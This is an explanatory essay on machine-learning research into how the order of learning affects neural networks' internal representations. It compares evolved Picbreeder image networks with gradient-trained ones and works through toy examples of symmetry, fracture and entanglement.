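# How the order of learning shapes a neural network's internal representations

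## What does it mean to say that a network represents something well or badly?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set from examples during training. Two trained networks can give identical answers but compute them differently. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, therefore argued that good performance does not guarantee a good internal representation. A representation here is the pattern of internal activity, and the weights producing it, by which a network encodes its inputs and what it has learned. They also proposed that the order in which a network encounters and learns regularities (rules or symmetries that hold across many cases, such as the two sides of a face matching) may determine whether its representation is orderly or fragmented.

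Networks can produce the same outputs with different internal representations. This is a mathematical fact that hardly anyone disputes. The disagreement is over whether such differences matter in practice, and whether the order of learning produces them. Kumar and colleagues offered direct evidence on a small scale, from a few networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. People bred some of these networks by picking the images they liked, and the others were trained in the ordinary way to copy the resulting images.

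### The parts of a network and how they learn

A network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation for that input. A common choice of fixed function is relu, short for rectified linear unit: relu(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Units that sit between the input and the output are hidden units. With one hidden layer and a single input x, the whole network is the formula

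f(x) = a₁σ(w₁x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂x + b₂) + … + aₙσ(wₙx + bₙ)

where σ is the fixed function, the w's are the weights into the hidden units, the b's are the biases and the a's are the weights out.

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. A standard loss is the squared error, (f(x) − y)² for a desired output y, averaged over the training examples. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. These steps are repeated many thousands of times, and the training path is the sequence of weight settings (and so of functions) that the network passes through. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, estimates each step from a random sample of the examples. Kumar and colleagues use "conventional SGD" to mean SGD with a fixed architecture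 and a single fixed objective, to avoid blaming every possible use of the method. Generalisation is good performance on inputs that were absent from training.

Nothing in this procedure rewards a tidy arrangement of the hidden units. They enter the calculation only through their effect on the output.

### Why the loss leaves the inside open

Two weight settings that give the same outputs have the same loss, so loss can't distinguish them. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the transformations that change a network's weights without changing the function it computes.

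Some differences between representations are trivial. Swapping two hidden units, along with the weights attached to them, changes only their numbering. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) states that hidden layers of widths n₁ to n_L allow at least n₁! × … × n_L! such relabellings, so a single layer of ten units has at least 3,628,800. Rescaling is also trivial. Since relu(cz) = c·relu(z) for any positive c, doubling a relu unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Any claim that one representation is better than another should still hold after changes of this kind.

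Networks that compute the same function can also differ more substantially. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied networks with two layers of weights and no σ, so that the output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged but changes the hidden activity from W₁x to QW₁x, which may stretch or shear it. The full set of solutions permits almost any hidden activity. In one demonstration, where the task was to place items in a hierarchy, they chose a perfect solution whose hidden activations formed the shape of an elephant when plotted. Conversely, networks with the same hidden similarities between inputs can compute different functions.

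A network without σ is a simplified model. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. They trained networks with two relu units on XOR, the task of detecting when exactly one of two inputs is on, and found six distinct solutions from random starting weights. These fall into two families, which compute different functions that agree on the task. When networks have more units than the task needs, two of them can compute the same function on every possible input, yet the similarities between hidden responses can differ so much that the networks look almost unrelated. Adding units widens the range of possible geometries up to a limit.

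That result should be read with some caution, because part of the variation comes from units that do no work. An extra unit with an outgoing weight of zero, for example, changes the measured similarities but not the network's output. A network with such units is not necessarily a bad one. Theiss and colleagues also show that, under certain conditions, the equivalent weight settings with the smallest sum of squared weights all share one geometry. So something other than the loss can determine the geometry when the loss does not. A training procedure that favors some solutions over others might do this, which is how the training path could matter.

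Testing a network on fresh data doesn't settle how well it represents something either. Braun and colleagues found that robustness to noise in the *weights* ties the hidden activity to the structure of the task, but low generalisation error and robustness to noise in the inputs do not. This gives some support to the weight sweep, one of the methods Kumar's team use, in which they change a single weight through a range of values and watch how the output changes.

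### Four words: fractured, entangled, unified, factored

A representation is fractured when several disconnected mechanisms encode one concept. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one mechanism for counting bricks and another for counting apples. This is redundant, but the bigger problem is that improvements to one mechanism don't carry over to the others. If a model does arithmetic in one place for calculus and in another for physics, a better method learned in calculus won't improve its arithmetic in physics.

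A representation is entangled when things that should vary independently cannot be changed separately. One example is an image generator in which the units that alter a person's hair colour also alter the foliage in the background.

A fractured entangled representation (FER) has both faults. The opposite ideal is a unified factored representation (UFR), in which the network encodes each concept once and keeps independent concepts separate. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may never achieve it.

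They expect the two faults to occur together, but either can occur without the other. A model that kept its brick-counter and its apple-counter completely isolated would be fractured but not entangled. If it instead had a single counter that also shifted its estimate of the objects' colour, it would be entangled but not fractured. Older research on "disentangled" representations makes much the same distinction. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, start from a table of how much each unit contributes to predicting each underlying factor, such as an object's size or colour. Their disentanglement score is high when each unit matters for only one factor, and their completeness score is high when each factor depends on only one unit. They report the scores separately because the two "capture distinct criteria".

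These terms match Kumar's only loosely, though. A concept that ten units encode jointly gets a lower completeness score even if the ten work as one mechanism, in which case the representation is not fractured in Kumar's sense. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) notes that researchers disagree about whether concentrating each concept in a few units is desirable at all.

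Disentanglement scores can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a generator has a hair setting h and a foliage setting f, and that one hidden unit carries h + f while another carries h − f. Each unit responds to both settings, so this arrangement gets the worst possible disentanglement score. But half the sum of the two units is h, and half their difference is f. If further training adjusts the weights into these units to change only the hair, both units shift by the same amount, so their difference stays the same and the foliage doesn't change. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) makes the general point that two independent computations can involve every neuron and still occupy distinct subspaces, or separate sets of directions in the space of activations. Mixed units therefore do not prove entanglement, which depends on whether one thing can be changed without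 changing the other.

### One function, two networks

The function 2|x| is twice the distance of x from zero. Its one regularity is a mirror symmetry, meaning its value at −x always equals its value at x.

Network A has one hidden unit that computes |x| and one adjustable weight w, so its output is w|x|, with w = 2. Network B has two hidden units, relu(x), which is active only for positive inputs, and relu(−x), which is active only for negative ones. Each has its own weight, so the output is u·relu(x) + v·relu(−x), with u = v = 2. Because relu(x) + relu(−x) = |x|, the two networks give the same output for every input, whether or not it was in the training set, and no loss computed from outputs alone can distinguish them. But Network A's wiring makes its output symmetric around zero, while Network B is fractured, because its symmetry depends on two separate weights that happen to be equal.

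If one weight is changed to 3, Network A computes 3|x|, which is steeper but still symmetric. Network B, with u = 3, has slope 3 on the right and slope 2 on the left, so it is no longer symmetric. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) interprets FER in this way, as a gap between representations that are equivalent on observed data but disagree after an intervention.

The same difference determines what the networks learn next. Suppose the target changes to 3|x| and only positive examples are available, say x = 1 with a desired output of 3. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for Network A's weight is w − 3, which starts at −1. With steps of half the gradient, w goes from 2 to 2.5, 2.75, 2.875 and on towards 3. Network A's output at x = −1 also approaches 3, which is correct, though the network has not been trained on any negative examples with the new slope. In Network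 B, u goes through the same values, so both networks converge to a perfect fit on the training data. But the gradient for v is the error multiplied by relu(−1), which is zero, so v and the output at x = −1 both stay at 2.

The example slightly favors Network A, which has the unit |x| ready-made. Suppose it must instead build that unit from trainable parts, so that its output is w·(p·relu(x) + q·relu(−x)), starting from w = 2 and p = q = 1. Training on positive examples then changes w and p but not q. Gradient descent in small steps stops at about w = 2.20 and p = 1.36, which gives the desired slope of 3 on the right but only 2.20 on the left. About a fifth of the correction carries over, because a shared weight helps only to the extent that training changes it, and here p changed more than w.

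Symmetry is also not good in itself. If the new target had had slope 3 on the positive side and slope 2 on the negative side, Network B would have been correct on the negative side and Network A wrong.

Entanglement is the reverse case, in which one weight controls things that should vary independently. Suppose a network sets the brightness of the hair in a picture to s·h and that of the foliage to s·f, with one shared weight s = 2. A second network uses two separate weights, both equal to 2, and draws identical pictures. If each is trained to make the hair brighter, with no check on the foliage, only the first brightens the foliage too. The first network is not fractured, since the weight occurs only once. Sharing a weight was an advantage in Network A, but it is a fault here because hair and foliage follow no common rule and merely happened to have the same brightness factor. Telling the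 two cases apart requires knowing what ought to vary together, which the wiring alone does not show.

So a more compact representation is not necessarily better. The entangled picture network is the more compact of the two. Kumar and colleagues likewise note that the most compressed network that draws their skull image might have no separate way to make the skull wink or open its jaw.

These examples show what is possible in networks with two or three weights. They are not evidence of how often training produces something like Network B, let alone of what happens inside large models.

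### Representational optimism

Kumar and colleagues oppose what they call representational optimism, the view that good representations develop on their own as data and computing power increase. They say people rarely state this view outright, so it may be more an expectation than a doctrine. It is a reasonable expectation. OpenAI's language models GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each did much more than the one before, and it is hard to see how a system could improve across so many tasks while its internals got no better. Optimists study those internals to understand and control the models, but they do not expect to find fundamental flaws. An optimist shown a fractured network can reply that enough data will remove the fracture, or that the fracture does not matter as long as the outputs are right.

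A later paper with two of the same researchers, *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), describes a stronger version of the optimist's view, that networks with low loss *invariably* learn good representations. Network B refutes this version but not the 2025 one, which concerns what training tends to produce at scale. Bad solutions can exist even if training seldom reaches them, and there is evidence on the optimist's side. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) shows that transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, learn representations that are "factored" in an exact sense, meaning that the network tracks each independent part of a process in its own subspace, at right angles to the others. For ten independent two-state parts, this takes 10 dimensions, while a joint description of all their combinations takes 1,024.

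The optimist's two replies also depend on each other more than they appear to. A few negative examples would have moved Network B's second weight to 3 and made its outputs correct everywhere, but they would not have merged the two weights into one. More data can therefore correct the behaviour without removing the fracture, and the optimist then has to argue that the fracture is harmless. It is harmless until something changes again and the new examples cover only part of the range. Kumar and colleagues think this is the normal condition at the frontier of knowledge, where data are sparse almost by definition. They expect the damage to show up there, in generalisation, in creative work and in learning new things without starting over, although the algebra does not establish this.

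Their side of the argument also has a difficulty, because bad representations are hard to recognise. Sheppard and colleagues concede that a representation people cannot interpret may still be excellent, and they say that nobody yet understands good representation well enough to tell an alien but excellent one from a bad one. A messy appearance is therefore weak evidence that a representation is bad. A better test, used in the |x| example, is to disturb a weight or retrain on part of the range and see whether the regularity survives. Testing whether the training path is responsible also requires a pair of networks with the same outputs but different training histories, and such pairs are rare.

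## What did the comparison of evolved and trained image networks find?

Kumar and colleagues took a network that users of a picture-breeding website had evolved to draw a skull, trained a second network by gradient descent to draw the same skull, and compared how the two work internally. The two pictures look identical. The evolved network builds its skull from a small set of mostly symmetric patterns, while the trained one combines irregular patterns and produces symmetry only at the output. The contrast is easy to see, but the team offer few measurements. Most of the doubts concern what their tests detect and how well three pictures can support a general claim.

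### A network that draws one picture

The networks are compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs), which Kenneth Stanley, one of Kumar's co-authors, introduced in 2007. A CPPN takes the position of one pixel and returns that pixel's colour. Its inputs are the coordinates x and y, which each run from −1 to 1 across the picture, a distance from the centre, d = 1.4√(x² + y²), and a constant 1. Its outputs are three raw numbers for hue, saturation and brightness. To turn these into a valid colour, a fixed rule wraps the hue into the range from 0 to 1, clips the saturation to that range, and clips the absolute value of the brightness to it as well. Running the network once per pixel draws the whole picture, at any resolution.

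The picture is therefore a complete record of the CPPN's behaviour, at least at that resolution. Colouring each pixel according to a hidden unit's activation there gives a similar map of everything that unit does. A language model has far too many possible responses to print in full on a page.

Different units in a CPPN can use different functions, each from a short list that includes the identity, sine, cosine and a Gaussian, G(z) = 2e^(−z²) − 1, which peaks at z = 0. The Gaussian and the cosine give the same value for z and −z, so a single unit can make a picture symmetric.

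Suppose a network has one hidden unit, G(2x), and uses the absolute value of its activation as the brightness of a grey picture. The centre line, where x = 0, is white. The activation crosses zero at about x = ±0.42, which gives two black lines, and then turns negative, so the picture brightens again towards the edges. If the weight changes from 2 to 3, both black lines move in to about ±0.28. Anything later layers compute from G(2x), y and d will also be symmetric. Mixing in a little plain x further on makes the two halves differ slightly, without the network having to describe each half separately. The skull has this kind of imperfect symmetry.

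A network built from separate left and right pieces, like Network B, could draw the same lines, but changing one of its weights might move only one line.

### Breeding pictures

These networks evolved through NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), a method that Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002. It evolves a network's wiring along with its weights. Each network's genome has two lists, one of units and their functions and one of connections and their weights. The first networks are small, and a mutation can alter a weight, add a unit, add a connection or split an existing connection. Each new gene gets a serial number so that the algorithm can line up shared genes when two networks breed. Over many generations, this produces an irregular web without loops, in which some connections skip several steps of the computation.

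Picbreeder was a public website where users bred pictures using a variant of NEAT. A user saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents. The program crossed the parents if there were several, mutated the result and displayed the next generation. Users could publish a picture, and anyone could continue breeding from it. The original NEAT separates networks into species to keep the population varied, but Picbreeder left this out because its users' different preferences already provided variety.

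Users had no set target, so according to Kumar and colleagues, someone whose egg began to look like a teapot could pursue the teapot. The vast majority of possible CPPNs produce shapeless blobs, yet people found thousands of interesting pictures this way, including the skull, a butterfly and an apple.

### Giving gradient descent the same network

To make the comparison fair, the team wanted SGD to search a space of networks that contained the evolved solution. They first tried keeping the evolved skull network's wiring, giving it random weights and training it to redraw the skull. All three attempts, from different random starts, got stuck far from the target.

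They then converted the evolved network into an ordinary layered one, a process they call layerization. It sorts the units so that each one comes after the units it takes input from, and puts units that can run in parallel in the same layer. It then finds the last layer that uses each unit's value and adds identity units to carry the value forward to that layer. For example, if a unit in layer 2 feeds a unit in layer 7, copies of its value pass through layers 3, 4, 5 and 6. The result is the smallest layered network that can hold the whole computation, with each layer taking input only from the one before it. It performs exactly the same calculation as the evolved network.

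For the trained version, the team kept this layered architecture and its mixture of fixed functions but set all the weights to new random values. The evolved weights had already shown that this architecture could draw the skull in an orderly way. If training did not find such a solution, the architecture's capacity could not be the reason.

The two networks still differ in more than their training histories. The evolved network is sparsely wired, and the conversion leaves its unused connections at zero, whereas training starts with every connection nonzero. All of the trained network's units are therefore active from the start, which by itself would tend to raise the number of different patterns inside it.

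Training minimised the squared error on a 256 × 256 pixel image for 100,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.003. Every step used all 65,536 pixels, so there was no random sampling, despite the name "SGD". No pixels were held out, and both networks give the right colour across the whole grid, so the comparison doesn't test which network is better at unseen pixels.

### Inside the two skulls

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones. Particular units correspond to the overall shape of the skull and to the eyes, nose and mouth. Only 24 of the hidden maps are patterns that no earlier layer contains. Most of the others are copies that the identity units carry forward.

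Among the trained network's 12 layers below its output, Kumar and colleagues find no layer that encodes the two sides of the skull as symmetric. Many of the network's maps show fine ripples that look little like a skull. It also has far more distinct patterns than the evolved network, although the team gives no count.

Such parts can add up to a clean picture if their irregularities cancel. Suppose one unit carries s + r, where s is a symmetric shape and r is a ripple, and another carries s − r. Their average is s. As with the hair and foliage settings in the earlier example of mixed units, the untidiness of the two units does not show that anything is wrong. But the ripples cancel only if the weights are balanced. If the weight on the first unit rises by 10%, the average becomes 1.05s + 0.05r, and some of the ripple appears in the picture.

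Weight sweeps test for this sort of dependence. In the evolved skull, sweeping one weight opens and closes the mouth vertically and leaves the rest of the face largely unchanged. Sweeping another makes the skull wink, which breaks the symmetry in an orderly way and leaves the skull recognisable. In the trained network, sweeps distort the picture and usually destroy its symmetry in no coherent way. Kumar's team report that this holds for all of its weights.

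The sweeps are better evidence of fracture than the maps. A map shows how a unit behaves at one setting of the weights, and many harmless arrangements can look strange. A sweep shows whether the two halves of the face change together when a weight changes, as they should if the network uses one encoding for both.

### The butterfly and the apple

The same procedure gave much the same result for the butterfly. Symmetry appears early in the evolved network, and sweeps change the butterfly in recognisable ways while keeping its wings symmetrical. The trained network encodes the left and right wings separately, and its sweeps often break the symmetry.

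The apple tests whether a network keeps different things apart, which makes it a more useful addition than a second symmetric picture. The evolved network handles the background, the body of the apple and the stem separately and combines them later. Changing a single weight swings the stem around the top of the apple without disturbing the rest. Gradient descent (here with a learning rate ten times smaller) produced a network that models the body and stem together. Kumar and colleagues looked in this network for sweeps like the evolved ones. Some altered the apple's size but also changed the stem, and in others the stem changed colour with the background. This is entanglement in the sense defined earlier. The claim is easier to defend than those about symmetry, since few people would say that a stem's colour should depend on the background's.

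Sheppard and colleagues later repeated the butterfly part of the experiment as a baseline for a training method meant to produce tidier representations. They trained for 50,000 steps with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts each weight's step size. Their ordinary network again had irregular, high-frequency maps that did not capture the butterfly's symmetry. The finding therefore does not depend on one optimiser, but the replication is not fully independent because Joel Lehman and Stanley co-wrote both papers.

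The mixture of sines, Gaussians and other activation functions might also be at fault, since layered networks rarely combine so many and gradient descent might handle them poorly. To test this, Kumar's team trained standard networks with only ReLU units on all three pictures. The skull network's hidden maps now contained skull shapes, but with erratic ripples that cancelled out by the output. The butterfly network's maps were often asymmetric, and the apple network's maps showed no clear division into parts.

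This answers the worry about unusual functions only for the trained networks, because there is no evolved relu network to compare them with. A single relu unit also cannot produce a mirror-symmetric response to x, whereas a Gaussian unit can. A relu network needs at least two units, such as relu(x) and relu(−x), whose outputs a later unit can add. A relu network that starts from raw coordinates will therefore have some asymmetric maps even if it later encodes the symmetry well, but the ripples are harder to explain this way.

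### Could the order be hidden in another basis?

The trained skull network might have an orderly representation spread across combinations of units, as with the mixed hair and foliage units, and maps of individual units would miss it. Kumar and colleagues give two replies to this objection.

The first uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a layer's activity varies most across the pixels, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Drawing a map for each direction made the trained skull look slightly more organised, but still far less organised than the evolved one. As the team acknowledge, PCA is only one way to choose directions, so this test alone cannot rule out a better one.

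Their second reply avoids choosing. They pick a column w of a layer's weight matrix at random, pick a random direction v of length one, and replace w with w + tv while varying t. Rather than changing one weight, this changes a whole column together. It is equivalent to changing a single weight after a random rotation of the matrix. The evolved skull again changed in meaningful ways and kept its symmetry, while the trained one fell into meaningless distortions. (The text describes this experiment as using the skull, whereas the caption to the pictures names the butterfly.)

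The random sweeps do not cover every possible change of basis. Each sweep rotates one side of the matrix, but the column still belongs to a single unit, so the other side stays in its original basis. A fully neutral sweep would randomise both sides. This limitation probably matters little, given how large the difference is.

Any weighted sum of mirror-symmetric maps is itself mirror-symmetric, so a layer whose maps were all symmetric would look symmetric in every basis. No rotation could have turned such a layer into the asymmetric one that gradient descent produced. But the trained network might still contain symmetric directions alongside many asymmetric ones, like the s and r in the example above, and a change of basis could reveal them. The PCA maps are slightly tidier, which is compatible with this being partly true.

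The same answer does not work for the apple, because directions for stem, body and background can be separate in one basis and mixed in another. The argument against a hidden order here therefore depends on the sweeps.

### Which sweeps, and what a sweep rewards

Kumar and colleagues had too many weights to print a sweep of each, so they chose a selection. They say they looked for sweeps that showed each method in its best light while remaining representative of the majority. They also published the complete set for all three pictures, so readers can check for cherry-picking, but viewers still have to judge for themselves what counts as a "meaningful" change.

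A separate group, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), turned that judgement into a score in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. For each non-zero weight in a network, they change the weight slightly, redraw the picture and ask a vision-language model (an AI model that can answer questions about images) whether the picture still shows the object, such as a skull. The score is the proportion of weights for which the answer is yes.

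They used it to compare trained networks after pruning, which means removing units or weights and then training what remains. Three standard pruning methods scored 0 on the skull, the butterfly and the apple. The group's own method, which removes units whose maps nearly duplicate another map in the same layer, scored above zero on all three. Every method left the same number of weights. The zeros agree with the earlier report of meaningless sweeps and do not depend on anyone's selection. However, they come from pruned networks, and in a small network each weight may carry more of the picture, so disturbing it would do more damage.

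The score also measures something narrower than good structure. A weight passes if changing it leaves the object recognizable, so a weight with no visible effect passes, as does one that neatly opens the mouth. Do and colleagues call the measure imperfect but find that it agrees with their visual comparisons.

In all tests of this type, a disturbance of the same size can also have different effects in different networks. For example, after the harmless rescaling of a relu unit described earlier, adding 0.1 to one of its halved outgoing weights has twice the effect it had before. A sweep over a fixed range can therefore make the same function look sturdier or more fragile depending on how the network scales its weights, and rotating the matrix does not remove this problem. Differences in scale could exaggerate how much a picture changes, but it is hard to see how they would turn a coherent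 wink into incoherent noise or make the colour of a stem follow the background.

The evolved networks' history also gives them an advantage in weight sweeps. A sweep changes a weight and looks at the resulting picture, which is close to what Picbreeder did every generation when it mutated its networks and displayed the offspring. Networks whose mutants looked like new faces gave users more to choose from than networks whose mutants looked like damaged versions of the parent, so they were more likely to have descendants. Weight sweeps therefore test the evolved skull on something close to what its ancestors went through, while the loss used to train the other skull did not depend on the pictures produced by nearby weight settings.

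The difference is still real, and Braun and colleagues' result on noise in the weights suggests that a long history of surviving mutation might even tie a network's hidden activity to the structure of its picture. The sweeps show that a particular kind of change leaves the evolved pictures coherent, but they cannot show by themselves that the evolved networks are better in every respect.

### Three pictures from one website

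The version of the paper that Kumar and colleagues posted on 27 October 2026 is based on only three Picbreeder networks, which they chose from a collection of thousands. They call the skull a canonical example of a unified factored representation, so it is worth studying but may not be typical.

Their main reply is to cite an earlier and wider survey, *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2018), by Joost Huizinga, Stanley and Jeff Clune. The three built software for exploring Picbreeder networks and were the first to publish weight sweeps of them. Canalization is a biological term for development that reaches much the same form despite disturbances. According to Kumar's team, the survey found that Picbreeder networks commonly preserved important regularities and offered separate control over things a person would want to vary,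 such as the size of an apple and the angle of its stem. The networks could adapt in directions that people liked while resisting harmful mutations.

So the evidence for the evolved half of the comparison comes from more than three pictures. However, the survey did not include a matching network trained by gradient descent for each evolved one, and "commonplace" does not specify a rate. Stanley and Clune also co-wrote the later paper. Running the full comparison on a few hundred randomly chosen Picbreeder networks would show how often the contrast appears, and it would take little compute because each network needs only one small picture as its target.

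Some checks are not possible with Picbreeder because it was a single experiment with human users. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt it with vision-language models making the choices. Their networks use nearly the same inputs and outputs as Picbreeder's and evolve by NEAT. They aimed to recreate the original conditions but not necessarily the results, and they explicitly say they do not try to reproduce the quality of the representations. The rebuilt system could supply new evolved networks for the comparison, but it does not by itself confirm the original finding.

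Do and colleagues found that gradient descent does not always produce a patchwork like the trained skull's. They took the layered versions of the Picbreeder networks, kept the weights of exactly 0 or 1 that carry the evolved wiring, randomised the rest and trained with Adam. With suitable settings, the networks developed partly organised features, many of them symmetric about the vertical axis. The structure was fragile and fell short of the evolved original, but it came closer than might be expected from the three failed attempts on the skull's unconverted wiring. The researchers' pruning method also produced some symmetric features for pictures from outside Picbreeder. The comparison of evolved and trained networks still does not show which of the many differences between their histories is responsible for the difference in their features.

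### What a toy can establish

The most obvious objection is that a network drawing one skull is a toy example. Its only independent inputs are the two coordinates, and it is trained on every pixel of its only picture. A language model processes an enormous range of inputs, almost none of which appeared in its training data in exactly that form, and it has many chances to learn that different cases follow the same rule.

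Kumar and colleagues reply that the whole picture should be compared with everything a larger model can do, not with a single image from an image generator, because each pixel is a separate input with its own output. By this analogy, the network trained to produce the skull is like what they call an imposter, a system that correctly answers every question anyone could ask but is disordered inside.

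The analogy explains why they chose CPPNs, but it does not show that the result holds for larger models. In a large model, messy internals could always reflect gaps in the training data or hidden errors in behaviour. The skull example rules out both explanations, because the internal difference remains even though training covered the entire grid and the output is right. But training on a single picture does little to favour encoding one half of the face and reusing it for the other, since the data fits "faces are symmetric" and "this half looks like this and that half looks like that" equally well. Training on many skulls would be different, and the October 2026 version lists that experiment as future work.

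Kumar's team argue that a network which encodes symmetry once can serve as a starting point for new faces, and that one which does not will struggle to learn or invent them. The sweeps make this plausible because they show which pictures each network can produce after one change, but they don't test learning. To test the claim directly, one would train both skull networks on a new expression or a second object, and compare how quickly they learn it and how much of the original they keep.

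Work of that kind appears to be on its way. Sheppard and colleagues say that Picbreeder networks are suited to continual learning, and they cite a technical report by Lehman and Stanley (2026), *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, which their reference list gives as forthcoming. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new.

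## Why might learning a regularity early lead to a better representation?

Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference between the two skulls largely to the order in which their features appeared. The evolved network's ancestors produced symmetric images before any of those images looked like a skull, so the skull inherited its symmetry. Gradient descent had to produce the whole picture at once from random weights. The explanation is plausible, and a short derivation shows that gradient descent can preserve a symmetry once a network has it. But nobody appears to have varied the order while holding everything else fixed, and Picbreeder differed from ordinary training in several other ways that might explain the result.

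### The argument from order

Picbreeder recorded the skull's ancestry, which spans 74 generations. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, reproduce several of the skull's ancestors, which look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Kumar and colleagues place the arrival of left-right symmetry between generations 20 and 36. A pattern with eyes and a mouth also came before anything that looked like a skull. They think the symmetry arose by chance and then served as the basis for what followed.

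The next premise is that later changes built on the early ones instead of replacing them. Huizinga and colleagues found good examples of this in their survey of Picbreeder networks. Because each gene keeps its serial number, they could follow a connection down a lineage. In a picture called "Doorknob", one connection changes only the size and shape of the keyhole. In a descendant 61 generations later, which shows an object in a spotlight, the same connection changes only the size of the object. After another 35 generations, it changes only the size and shape of a standing man. They also found that a crude face inside one early network survived, in altered form, in many later faces.

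This persistence was partly built in, because Picbreeder had no mutation that deleted units or connections. But the lack of deletions can't explain why the connection kept a similar function, since mutations could still change its weight and everything around it.

The third premise concerns a learner that encounters every subject at once. During pre-training, when a language model learns from a huge mixed collection of text, it sees arithmetic and calculus together. Calculus requires some arithmetic, but the model's general arithmetic is not yet good enough to use. Kumar and colleagues argue that training then tends to produce makeshift arithmetic that works only within calculus, and that the same may happen in every other subject that needs arithmetic. This depends on when the model *masters* arithmetic, since it could see both subjects from the start and still master one much earlier.

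Finally, they argue that merging the duplicates later is harder than avoiding them, and would probably take a lot of data or computing power, if it is possible at all. Stanley makes the same point in an interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 316*, where he says that cleaning up a bad representation would take a lot of resources even if it worked. Neither source measures the resources needed, so this is the least supported of the four premises.

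### Arithmetic and calculus in three numbers

A toy model shows how the last two premises could be true. Let s be the strength of a general arithmetic skill, which gives correct answers to arithmetic questions when s = 1. The model can answer calculus questions by using that skill through a link of strength g, or by using a separate patch of strength c. Its output on calculus questions is gs + c, and the correct value is again 1. All three numbers start at zero, and the model is trained by gradient descent in small steps to reduce half the squared error on whichever questions are in the training data.

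Let e = 1 − gs − c be the shortfall on calculus questions. At each step, c grows in proportion to e, while g grows in proportion to s times e. The link g therefore grows slowly when the skill s is weak, and not at all when s is zero.

If the network learns arithmetic first, s is 1 when calculus begins. The link and the patch then grow at almost the same rate, and each ends near 0.5. If it learns both together, the patch grows faster at first and ends at about 0.72, with the link at 0.28. If it learns calculus first, s is zero throughout, so the link never grows and the calculus answers come entirely from the patch. Teaching arithmetic afterwards raises s to 1 but leaves the link at zero, because the calculus answers are already right and there is no error left to change it.

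All three networks answer every question correctly. Suppose the target for arithmetic then changes, and further training on arithmetic alone raises s by 0.2. The calculus output rises by about 0.10 in the network that learned arithmetic first, by 0.06 in the network that learned both together, and not at all in the network that learned calculus first.

So order can matter in the way Kumar and colleagues suggest, even when the architecture, starting weights and final performance are the same. The effect is partial here, since half of the solution still comes from the patch even with the best order. It also depends on the starting point, and a network that began with a strong link would share more. The model doesn't show how large the effect is in a real network.

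### What people can do besides learning in order

Kumar and colleagues don't think order explains everything. They doubt that anyone could work out the right order for all human knowledge by hand, and ask, for example, whether a model would need to learn about toasters before ovens. They also think people have two abilities that current language models lack.

One way to protect early learning is to ignore material the learner isn't ready for. A child who is learning to count will usually find calculus boring or incomprehensible and ignore it, so it has little chance to distort the child's arithmetic. In the toy model, this would mean ignoring calculus questions until s was close to 1.

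People can also reorganise what they know without new information. Kumar and colleagues compare this to owning two overlapping maps and suddenly realising that they show the same place. They add that people may hold several ways of thinking about something for a while and then keep the one that works best.

They support both suggestions with everyday observations, not experiments. The second suggestion also somewhat weakens the case that order matters, because a learner that is good at finding and merging its duplicates could learn things in a bad order and still end up with a unified representation.

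### How a symmetry can survive gradient descent

When the regularity is symmetry, we can show exactly why something a network learned early might last. The following illustrative derivation is not from Kumar and colleagues, but it uses their image networks, where d is a pixel's distance from the centre.

If a hidden unit receives wx + uy + vd + b and its weight w on the horizontal coordinate x is zero, it gives the same value at mirror-image points on the left and right of the picture. A network that ignores x can still, in principle, draw any left-right symmetric picture, because y and d together determine how far a pixel is from the vertical centre line.

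For a grey picture, let e be the output minus the target at a pixel, and let k be the rate at which the output changes as the unit's input rises. With squared error, the gradient for w is the average over all pixels of

2 · e · k · x

If the target and all the other hidden units are symmetric, e and k are the same at each pixel and its mirror image, but x has opposite signs. For example, with e = 0.2 and k = 1.5 at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, the two contributions are 0.3 and −0.3. Every pair cancels, so the gradient for w is exactly zero. A training step can change u, v, b and the later weights, but it leaves w unchanged. The network is still symmetric after the step, so the gradient for w is zero at the next step too.

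A similar argument applies to the unit G(2x) from the earlier example, which uses x but is still symmetric. Its slope has opposite signs on the two sides of the centre, so the contributions to the gradient for its bias cancel and the bias stays at zero. The contributions to the gradient for the weight of 2 do not cancel, because the slope and x change sign together. Training can therefore make the pattern wider or narrower but cannot move it off centre.

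This derivation shows how a symmetry persists, but not how a network acquires one. A network with random starting weights has a nonzero w in nearly every unit, so the pairs do not cancel, and the derivation gives no reason to expect w to move towards zero.

The result also holds only under fairly strict conditions. Training must use every pixel, as it did in the work by Kumar's team, because a random sample will include some pixels without their mirror images. The target must also be symmetric. The skull is only nearly symmetric, so its asymmetric part pushes w away from zero, although its symmetric part still exerts no push.

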